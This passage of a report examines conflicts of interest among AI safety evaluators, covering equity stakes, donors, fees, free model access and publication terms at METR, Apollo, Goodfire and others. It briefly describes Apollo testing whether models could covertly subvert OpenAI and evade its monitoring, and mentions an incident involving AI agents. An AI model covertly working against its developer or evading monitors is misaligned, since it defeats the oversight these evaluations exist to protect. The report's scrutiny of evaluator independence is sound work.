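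Gray Swan also said in the announcement that developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had cited it as a security evaluator in 11 recent system cards, the reports they publish on how they tested a model. It therefore earns money from companies whose models it evaluates. If Hendrycks had kept his shares, he would now have a financial interest in keeping several of xAI's competitors satisfied as customers. Newsom signed new California laws on AI audits in September 2026, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). These laws will be a fairer test of Gray Swan's promise to stay out of compliance auditing.

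### What the stake could have been worth

Gray Swan's statement did not give the size or value of Hendrycks's stake. Pirate Wires reported a price for only one early sale, a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government for work on safeguards and on measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The contract was evidence of demand from governments, but it is a poor guide to the company's value, since investors value a start-up mainly on what they expect it to earn later.

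The much larger figure that has circulated, about $20 million, refers to equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down, not to his Gray Swan stake. It comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill and wrote after the veto that Hendrycks had given away that amount in AI company equity because opponents were using it to discredit him. After readers questioned this, the author added a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The xAI figure is the blogger's report of Hendrycks's own claim.

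Without the real numbers, a formula can still show which facts would matter most. An advocate who owns part of a company can expect to gain from lobbying:

**expected gain = ownership share × rise in company value if the law passes × change in the chance of passage that the advocate brings about**

The second term is the difference between what the company would be worth with the law and without it. The third is the advocate's effect on whether the law passes. Someone who owns half of a company gains nothing by lobbying for a law that is certain to pass anyway, even if the law would make the company rich.

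Suppose, for illustration, that an advocate owns 10% of a start-up, that passing a bill would add $20 million to the company's value, and that the advocate's campaigning raises the bill's chance of passing by two percentage points. The advocate's expected gain is 0.10 × $20,000,000 × 0.02, or $40,000. That much money would matter to most people, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason for a year of campaigning.

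The rise in company value is the least certain of the three terms in this case, because it depends on everything that Gray Swan and its critics disagreed about. The table holds the other two fixed.

| Rise in company value if the law passes | Owner's 10% share of the rise | Expected gain from lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2 million | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| $20 million | $2 million | $40,000 |
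| $200 million | $20 million | $400,000 |

If Gray Swan was right that its business had nothing to do with the bill, the first row applies and the size of Hendrycks's stake is irrelevant. The last row would require the law to transform the company. That seems unlikely, because the bill would have covered only a handful of developers and the audits were three years away, although start-up valuations can rise on expectations alone.

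Two percentage points may be too low an estimate of the effect of someone whose organisation sponsored the bill. That effect could be at most SB 1047's whole chance of becoming law, which prediction markets put at 33% on the day before the veto, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the bill would have had no chance without the advocate, the expected gain in the $20 million case rises to $660,000. The markets' estimate in July may have been different. Wiener also had other sponsors and his own reasons for pursuing the bill, so any one person's true effect was probably far smaller than 33 percentage points.

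The formula treats the bill's contents as fixed, but a sponsor who gives technical advice can also influence what the law requires, and so how much it is worth to a particular company. A few words about which tests count could matter more to a testing vendor than a rise of several percentage points in the bill's chance of passing. A researcher could look for this kind of influence by comparing the sponsors' drafting suggestions with Gray Swan's product plans. The best public evidence on this point is the committee's claim that it added the audits itself, which favours Hendrycks.

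The middle column of the table helps explain why the two sides argued about different things. An owner's incentive to lobby depends on the figures in the last column, which are small under most assumptions. The public is more likely to notice the middle column, because an advocate who becomes $2 million richer when the bill passes looks compromised even if it would have passed without the advocate's help.

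### Real conflict or convenient attack?

Hendrycks had a conflict of interest under the usual definition, because he was asking legislators to pass a bill that could plausibly help a company he had a financial stake in.

Critics could also fairly complain about the timing. Hendrycks testified before Gray Swan had announced itself, so neither the public nor his opponents could take his stake into account. Gray Swan did not say in its statement whether he had told Wiener or the committee about it privately, which would make a considerable difference. He first responded to the criticism by explaining why the company would not benefit, and decided to divest about a week later. A short disclosure at the hearing would have taken little effort and made the Pirate Wires story much weaker.

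There are also good reasons to think the interest was marginal. Hendrycks had campaigned on the risk of extinction from AI before Gray Swan launched, and if his account of refusing the xAI shares is accurate, he had easier ways to make money. The Action Fund remained a sponsor of the bill after he agreed to give up the stake, which suggests that the stake had not been driving the campaign. But this is weak evidence, because abandoning the bill at that point would have been humiliating.

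Many of the bill's opponents had larger financial interests in the result. OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the companies most likely to face its requirements. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, ran a public campaign against it. According to From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, the start-up investor Y Combinator led a letter against it signed by over 140 start-ups. Astral Codex Ten also pointed to Ron Conway, an investor and major donor to Newsom, who apparently lobbied against the bill. It added that Conway's AI holdings were no larger than many other people's and that he might have believed the bill would harm innovation.

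Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, is the closest parallel to Hendrycks. She argued in Fortune that the bill would badly damage open-source AI, and opponents in Congress cited her article. Astral Codex Ten quoted a complaint that neither the article nor the politicians who relied on it mentioned her billion-dollar AI start-up, in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Legislators listened to her, as they did to Hendrycks, because of her expertise, and her financial interest was probably worth far more than his. A financial interest does not make either of them wrong about the bill, though the Assembly committee rejected one version of Li's concern, noting that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

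Astral Codex Ten noted that after the veto of SB 1047, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, no more than the Nasdaq index. Investors apparently did not think the bill would have cost these companies much. But we can infer almost nothing from this about how much Gray Swan stood to gain. An extra $10 million a year spent on testing would not noticeably affect Alphabet's share price, while it could transform a new company with a few customers.

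The opponents' interests are a good reason to doubt that they attacked Hendrycks only out of concern for ethics. But those interests don't refute the criticism, because he held the stake regardless of who pointed it out. People expect a venture capital firm to defend its investments, so they discount what it says. They trust a safety nonprofit more because they assume it has nothing to sell, so even a small undisclosed stake can mislead them more than a large, well-known one.

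## Shares in AI developers held by evaluators and their donors

Hendrycks decided to give up his Gray Swan stake about a week after critics pointed it out. People with shares in a large AI developer often cannot sell that quickly. Until Anthropic went public in November 2026, its shares had no open market, and staff could generally sell only when the company arranged a sale. A shareholder could in principle hand the shares back for nothing, but that is a lot to ask of someone whose savings are mostly in those shares. A researcher can therefore leave a developer for an evaluator, a foundation or a campaign group and still own part of the company they now judge.

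### How a stake builds up

Developers pay researchers partly in equity. The company promises a new employee shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, and the employee earns them in instalments over several years, a process called vesting. Someone who resigns loses whatever has not vested and normally keeps the rest.

Private companies usually restrict what shareholders can do with vested shares. A sale or gift may need the company's consent, and the company may have the right to buy the shares first. Most staff wait for a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares at a set price. Anthropic made one in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person. A former employee who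 had become an evaluator and wanted to give up their whole stake in Anthropic would still have had at least 80% of it afterwards.

A stock market listing eventually removes most of these limits. But KSL reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

An example shows how large a stake can become while its owner waits. Suppose a researcher left Anthropic in early 2025, after three years there, with vested shares worth $500,000, and joined an evaluator on a salary of $200,000. The researcher is imaginary, but the company valuations are real. The 2025 tender offer valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The researcher sold a fifth of the shares for $100,000 and kept $400,000 worth. By June 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The company had issued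 new shares to investors in the meantime, so each old share represented a smaller part of it. If this dilution cut the researcher's percentage of the company by a fifth, the remaining shares were worth:

**$400,000 × (965 ÷ 61.5) × 0.8 ≈ $5.0 million**

The stake is worth 25 years of the researcher's salary, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the researcher two and a half years' pay. An evaluation is unlikely to move the price that much. If a harsh report lowered it by 0.1%, the researcher would lose about $5,000, which is a weak reason to falsify anything. The incentive would be much stronger if the report could delay an important model. Disclosures can also go out of date quickly. A reader who learned of a $400,000 stake in 2025 would badly underestimate its value by the following summer.

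A former employer can also influence people after they leave. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had signed an exit agreement with OpenAI in which she promised not to disparage the company. She wrote that, as far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. But she thought signing had probably had some effect, because she wanted developers to trust her to keep agreements and protect confidential information. She had assumed that the promise did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She added that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of developers beyond a small circle.

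### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic. He would help design the constitution of Claude, the document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants its model to have. He also wrote that the technology Anthropic and similar companies were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He planned to accept equity and to try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall, but he recognised that some risk of distorted incentives remained.

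One reader asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable with this. The reader thought that anyone assessing Claude's character should, as a basic precaution, make sure they would not lose huge sums if they concluded that further training or release was unsafe. Carlsmith was going to work inside the company, but the objection applies at least as strongly to evaluators whose job is to be independent.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and saw two ways it could do harm. Equity might bias people's judgement of how dangerous a model is, or it might leave their judgement intact but give them a reason to act against it, because the best decision for the world could be bad for shareholders. The conflict would be sharpest if a company were deciding whether to drop out of the race to build advanced AI, because dropping out could cost staff a lot of money. He thought refusing equity would largely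 solve this, though employees who depend on a cash salary also have a reason not to make trouble.

He nevertheless decided to take the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He said he could do good by donating the money, but that he also wanted financial security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and the means to help his family. This was unusually candid, because many defences of holding equity mention only the charitable reasons.

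Developers could avoid the problem by paying safety staff in cash instead of equity. Carlsmith considered a version that kept their total pay comparable to that of other staff. He contrasted it with an informal expectation that safety staff refuse their equity, which would be a very large pay cut. Researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose jobs making models more capable.

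Comparable pay is hard to arrange. In the example above, $400,000 in cash would have matched the value of the shares in March 2025 but been worth less than a tenth of their value 15 months later. Cash would have been the better deal if Anthropic had failed, so offering it would not have been unfair. But to keep safety staff who expect the shares to rise, a company paying in cash would probably have to offer more than the shares' current price.

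An Anthropic employee in the same discussion defended keeping equity and donating it. The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and could not remember thinking about the equity's value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. The employee thought friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job were much larger sources of bias. Another participant replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing an effect is poor evidence that there is none. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to be convinced.

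The employee also admitted that shares pledged to charity are still a source of bias, because the charities receive more if the company does well. But the employee argued that giving up one person's shares would change little. Colleagues owned far more equity and planned to give it to similar causes, so anyone who cared about those causes already had almost the same reason to want Anthropic to prosper. If this argument is right, even an evaluator with no shares has an interest in Anthropic's success whenever it hopes that Anthropic's staff will fund its work or its friends' work.

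The critics were right about people whose findings can stop a release. Colleagues may well distort their judgement more than shares do, but the company could still remove the distortion from shares by changing how it pays them. One critic added that the danger from a particular model will rarely be obvious, and that even honest people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. The case against shares is weaker for employees with little say over safety decisions. A proposal to bar lead auditors from owning equity in the companies they assess makes a similar distinction for outsiders.

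### Warnings that cost the speaker money

Equity could also make a warning more credible. One participant in the Carlsmith discussion observed that someone who owns shares in a developer and calls its products dangerous is arguing against their own financial interest. The reply was that this works mainly inside the company, where an employee can tell colleagues that a decision will hurt everyone's shares, including the speaker's. Outsiders find it hard to tell what benefits a developer. Many believe that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and a shareholder's warning may only confirm that suspicion.

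Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. In a post that received more than 115 million views, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

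Coxon kept no Anthropic shares, whereas researchers who had resigned over safety after years at a company had presumably kept their vested shares. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A warning that damaged only Anthropic might have benefited OpenAI, but Coxon's was about the whole industry and was more likely to hurt both companies.

Giving up his shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his prediction more accurate. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually make developers cut corners. His warning was a forecast rather than a report of misconduct, so readers should judge it on its reasoning.

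### Donors who own part of a developer

An evaluator whose staff own no shares in AI developers may still rely on donors who do. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, was an early funder of Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic*. He also funds safety nonprofits through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists Tallinn as the source of a 2025 grant to METR of $120,000 plus $428,000 that included matching funds. The wiki is a secondary source and marks this entry as needing attention. METR confirms that it has received support on the fund's recommendation.

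METR assesses Anthropic and, if the wiki's figures are right, has accepted about half a million dollars from Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's early investors. But the grant is less than 1% of METR's recent $71 million in commitments, so METR could easily do without it. Tallinn would have had much more influence over a small organisation that relied on him for most of its budget.

Coefficient Giving has a similar link through Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who is its main funder together with his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the same wiki, he was another early funder of Anthropic. The kind of conflict this creates depends on who owns the stake now. If Moskovitz owns it himself, he gets richer when Anthropic's value rises. If he has moved it to a charity, he can't spend it on himself, but the charity still has more to give away when the value rises.

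Some organisations that measure AI progress rely heavily on Coefficient's money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, and more than $34 million in total since March 2025. Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that compares developers' models on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Moskovitz's interest in Anthropic could affect those comparisons only if it influenced Coefficient's grantmakers and they influenced Epoch's staff, or if the staff guessed what the donor wanted. Coefficient's conflict-of-interest policy applies to its own staff's decisions. Direct interference seems unlikely. A more plausible risk is that a grantee, without being asked, avoids work it expects its largest funder to dislike.

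Karnofsky's link with Anthropic was closer, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president. He has disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He was still a senior figure at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, when she helped found Anthropic. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on safety strategy. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that the company had not announced the appointment, though Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed the hire.

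A spouse's shares give a person much the same interest as their own would, since couples usually share their wealth. The AI newsletter Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from directly covering that company, but allows them to write about the wider industry. A foundation could apply the same rule to individual grants through recusal. The rule would work less well for someone who leads the foundation, because decisions about which kinds of AI safety work to fund affect Anthropic and its critics even when no grant mentions the company. None of this is evidence that Karnofsky decided any particular grant badly.

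### METR's rule on employees' gifts

METR used to accept donations from people who worked for developers. In 2025 it told prospective donors that it was open to such gifts within limits. For example, it would not take money from senior decision-makers, and developers' employees had to provide less than half of its funding. METR listed this policy among its conflicting incentives, along with the free model access it received. It said it needed the money to hire researchers for whom developers could otherwise outbid it.

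METR now says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It does not tell donors when or why it made this change, which must have come after its 2025 appeal.

The growth in developers' valuations is a likely explanation. A limit of just under half of METR's budget may have seemed cautious when few employees could sell their shares, but it would have allowed them a great deal of influence once they could make gifts of several million dollars. METR's recent fundraising also meant it could afford to refuse such gifts.

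Anthropic's matching scheme is another possible reason. According to the employee who had pledged half their equity, Anthropic matches gifts from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, and gifts from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. Three-quarters of a fully matched gift from an early employee would therefore come from Anthropic. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it could hardly have kept saying so if it had taken that money.

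The words "at the direction of" extend the rule to gifts made through donor-advised funds, which wealthy Americans often use. These funds are accounts held by a charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money but recommends where it should go. Legally, the gift then comes from the fund, so a rule that covered only gifts "by" employees would have missed many of the largest ones.

METR's rule depends on a donor's employer rather than the donor's investments. As worded, it stops an Anthropic engineer from giving METR $100 but does not cover a former engineer with $5 million in shares, an employee's spouse or an early investor such as Tallinn. There are practical reasons to treat employees differently. They may be responsible for the systems METR is assessing, they may know its staff, and METR can check their employer more easily than their investments. But if the worry is that a donor will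 profit from a favourable report, an early investor is a greater concern than most engineers.

### Anthropic's wealth and the safety groups

Anthropic's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, KSL reported. The founders could give away most of their shares and still keep control. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of share would let them largely run the company indefinitely.

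Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety groups, since charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expected AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

Some Anthropic employees wanted to fund safety work before they could sell their shares. Under Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, an employee would trade a financial interest in Anthropic shares for an outside donor's cash. The employee could give the cash immediately to a group such as MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, while the donor waited until the shares could be sold. By April 2025 Anthropic had shown little interest and was working on a different arrangement. The swap would have moved the conflict of interest from the employee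 to the donor, who would have had a reason to want Anthropic's value to rise.

Political donations are a better guide to what employees have done so far, because campaign finance law makes them public. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. Donors gave an average of over $12,500 each, which implies that there were about 70 of them. They appeared to favour candidates who wanted stricter AI rules than their opponents did, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. These donors evidently did not use their money to weaken regulation, but strict rules might suit Anthropic better than its rivals, in which case the donations would serve both the donors' principles and the value of their shares.

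If 1% of what the founders have pledged went to AI safety, nonprofits could receive $1.1 billion, about 16 times METR's $71 million. A safety group hoping for some of that money already has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic's staff, and to want the share price to hold up at least until the spring, when many of them can sell.

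## Fees, free model access and publication rights

Developers decide who sees their newest models and internal records and, under some contracts, what those people may publish. METR, for example, can turn down gifts from Anthropic's engineers but still needs Anthropic's permission to test an unreleased Claude. An evaluator can therefore have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company it assesses, even if neither it nor its donors hold shares in that company. Payment from the company for the work adds another reason.

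### Who pays for an evaluation

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. METR calls its free supply "significant" and uses it for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that withdrew its tokens would therefore disrupt METR's other work as well as its work on that developer.

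METR's description gives no value for the tokens, but a rough estimate is possible. OpenAI's researchers each spend around $600 a day on tokens, according to ITPro, and some use more than $7,000 worth. METR lists 25 technical staff. If each of them used $600 worth on 250 working days, the year's supply would be worth:

**25 × $600 × 250 = $3.75 million**

Buying that many tokens would have taken more than a quarter of METR's income in 2024, when it received $13.6 million in contributions. It would take about 5% of the $71 million more recently committed to METR, though donors may pay that sum over several years. METR's real usage could be well above or below this estimate, but the new money has clearly made METR less dependent on free tokens.

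Evaluators cannot buy early access, though. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. An ordinary customer could not have bought all of this. METR worked with the developer on 12 of the 15 reports it lists on particular models. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Once an American model is on sale, METR can test it through the ordinary paid service, but by then the public is already exposed to any danger it poses.

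Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. In its published norms, it argued that evaluators need proper pay if the field is to grow into something like an established industry. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also applies its recusal rule.

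The ban on contingent fees removes the crudest incentive, but a client can still hire another evaluator next year. If an evaluator earns $1 million from an annual assessment, and a harsh report would cut its chance of being rehired from 90% to 60%, that report would cost it an expected $300,000, even if the contract doesn't mention results and the client has made no threat. An evaluator with dozens of clients could absorb the loss, but one that specialises in the most advanced models cannot easily replace a client, because only a handful of companies build them. Apollo's published rules set no limit on how much of its income can come from a single developer.

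The ban on investments also has a gap, because it covers money from developers but not from a venture capital firm that owns a large share of a developer. This gap mattered little when Apollo was a nonprofit, but it has become more important now that Apollo has outside investors.

Fees also have advantages. They make an evaluator less dependent on donors, some of whom own part of a developer, and readers can understand a fee more easily than a gift of unpriced tokens. METR's approach gives a developer less financial influence over any particular report, but it works only while philanthropists will pay for a service that mainly concerns some of the world's richest companies.

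Anthropic does not pay METR, but it pays Accenture directly for the first phase of the work that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will do inside Anthropic, as the French technology site Clubic reported. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on it financially, which is compatible with paying Accenture if the fee is a tiny part of Accenture's income, as it probably is. But Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, so Accenture has more to lose than one fee. Anthropic thinks that government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay evaluators.

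### The evidence from medical research

The best evidence on whether funders influence research findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 19% to 51%). If 50 out of 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, about 67 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

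Poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they did better at keeping participants unaware of who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Sponsors can also influence a study in ways that those checks miss, such as testing a new drug against a weak dose of an old one or leaving a disappointing study unpublished.

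The 34% is a correlation and does not measure how much fees distort AI evaluations. It could arise because manufacturers sponsor trials of products that they have good reason to think will work. The reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Manufacturers also often design and run the trials they pay for, whereas Apollo is a separate organisation with its own reputation to protect. The review compared sources of funding, so it offers little evidence about METR, which takes no fee but needs access to models.

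A "favourable" result is also harder to define for an AI model than for a drug. A high score on a test of hacking ability is alarming to a regulator but may attract customers, so a developer might want either a high or a low score. The developer's interest is clearer when the evaluator is judging safeguards, because no developer wants a report that its monitoring does not work. A study of sponsorship in AI evaluation would do best to start with reports on safeguards, though there are still too few for a useful comparison.

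The medical findings are more useful for showing where bias might occur. A careful evaluator can run every test correctly and still be lenient in choosing what to test and how to describe the results. Readers of a drug trial can guard against this by checking the conclusions against the results, but an AI developer with the right to redact an evaluation can remove the results and leave only the conclusions.

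### Evaluators with products to sell

Some evaluators have a commercial interest beyond the fee. Apollo sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents. At OpenAI, Apollo will judge whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. An evaluator that sells monitoring has a reason to find a developer's own monitoring inadequate, because the developer might then buy something better. It also has a reason to please the developer, who is a potential customer. Apollo will also see how OpenAI monitors its models, which is useful to a company building a competing tool even if it discloses nothing.

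Building monitors gives Apollo both its expertise and these conflicts. An assessor who had never built one might miss a serious weakness. A reader could reasonably trust Apollo's account of a specific fault that OpenAI can check and dispute, but a general recommendation that developers buy outside monitoring would deserve more suspicion.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. The company works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and its researchers will use Goodfire's platform at OpenAI to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quoted, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and he was right. If Goodfire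 helps to fix a model during training and later tells the public how safe the model is, it will be assessing its own work.

A possible sale to OpenAI could also give Goodfire's owners a conflict of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners are not desperate to please OpenAI. But they may accept a higher offer later, and a hostile public report could discourage one. Their financial interest in such a sale would be far larger than any fee for an assessment. A ban on owning OpenAI shares would not remove that interest, because it comes from their shares in Goodfire.

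Goodfire's work is still just as useful to OpenAI, and a developer should want skilled outsiders to help it debug a training run. The problem is that OpenAI labelled Goodfire one of four "independent assessors" in its announcement, alongside organisations whose main task is to reach a conclusion about OpenAI that the public can read.

### How permission shaped METR's reports

METR has described its dependence on developers in unusual detail. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that its early tests of unreleased models were "informal". Developers gave METR some nonpublic access and computing credits, but no formal arrangement committed them to do so again.

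Later contracts were more formal but gave METR little editorial freedom. When it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required the right to review and approve the post. OpenAI had a legitimate reason for some review, because METR had seen sensitive information. But a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation, and an approval right lets it request changes for that purpose even when the wording reveals no secrets. METR did not accuse the team of doing this.

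METR negotiated better terms for its Frontier Risk Report on AI agents inside four developers. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which nonpublic information METR could disclose. METR based the public report, published in May 2026, on the information the companies had cleared and on public sources. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made only minor edits in response.

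The companies had another protection, however, because each could leave the exercise silently until it had approved the release of its information. METR acknowledged that a company could have withdrawn for any reason. If a fifth company had taken part, received a damning private report and left, readers would have seen the same list of four participants. There is no evidence that this happened, but a silent exit would be unlikely to leave any.

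The exit option could also influence a report on a company that stayed. METR had spent weeks on the work, and losing a participant would have made the report less informative and the next exercise harder to arrange. This could have made METR argue less hard with a company, even if the company never threatened to leave. But without the option, some of the four companies might have refused to take part, and the public would have learned less. METR could defend the option as a concession needed for a first attempt, but that defence would be weaker if the same clause remained after several rounds.

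Companies could also redact or anonymise any nonpublic information about themselves. METR noted a redaction in the report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. It did not note the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR could therefore truthfully say that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, even though readers had less evidence for them than METR did.

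The unflattering claims that METR left out were weak and marginal, and any good editor would have cut them. But METR's account does not establish whether it would have cut equally weak flattering claims, which is what matters. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for four competitors to cooperate, but customers and legislators would badly want to know whether one developer controls its agents much worse than the others, and METR's choice kept that from them.

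METR stood by its conclusions but called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should see. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was true of METR in early 2026, but it became less true after the Hugging Face attack, when developers needed credible outsiders to say that they were taking safety seriously.

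METR's need for good relations has not kept it from publishing harsh criticism. In May 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger from AI that helps to develop AI, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the results were nearly worthless as evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Three months later Anthropic gave METR a large amount of internal data for another study, and in October it gave a METR team the deepest access of any evaluator. One example cannot prove that criticism has no consequences for an evaluator, but one that feared immediate exclusion probably would not have published that review.

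METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, conducted jointly with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, was less straightforward. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, as Reuters reported, but said that redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

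The two nonprofits admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. The worry is reasonable, because softening a report slightly may be justified if the alternative is no report next time. But an evaluator can make the same argument about every report, and readers can't see how much has been softened. Changes to emphasis and tone are also the kind of influence that the Cochrane findings suggest watching for, since they can alter a conclusion without altering any results.

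### The negotiations over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication.

The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One precaution under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. The second precaution seems reasonable, but the first would make it hard for an evaluator to talk frankly with anyone.

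By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators. It told Reuters that the claim about control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

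These replies leave room for considerable control over publication, depending on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If almost everything an evaluator learns inside the company is confidential, such a clause works much like a veto. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

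### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters reported that six METR employees received desks, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

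METR accepted restrictions in return. The team works under binding confidentiality agreements and separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. The team cannot see customer data, privileged legal documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the issue is important enough.

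Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic has planned three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. An evaluator in the lowest tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. An evaluator in the middle tier sees more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. Anthropic says newcomers need to show that they can keep secrets and do the work. That is sensible for security, but it means an evaluator must impress Anthropic before it can publish criticism of the company without approval.

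OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November, and the one with Apollo is the most detailed. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI will provide relevant code, data and intermediate versions of models. It can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report.

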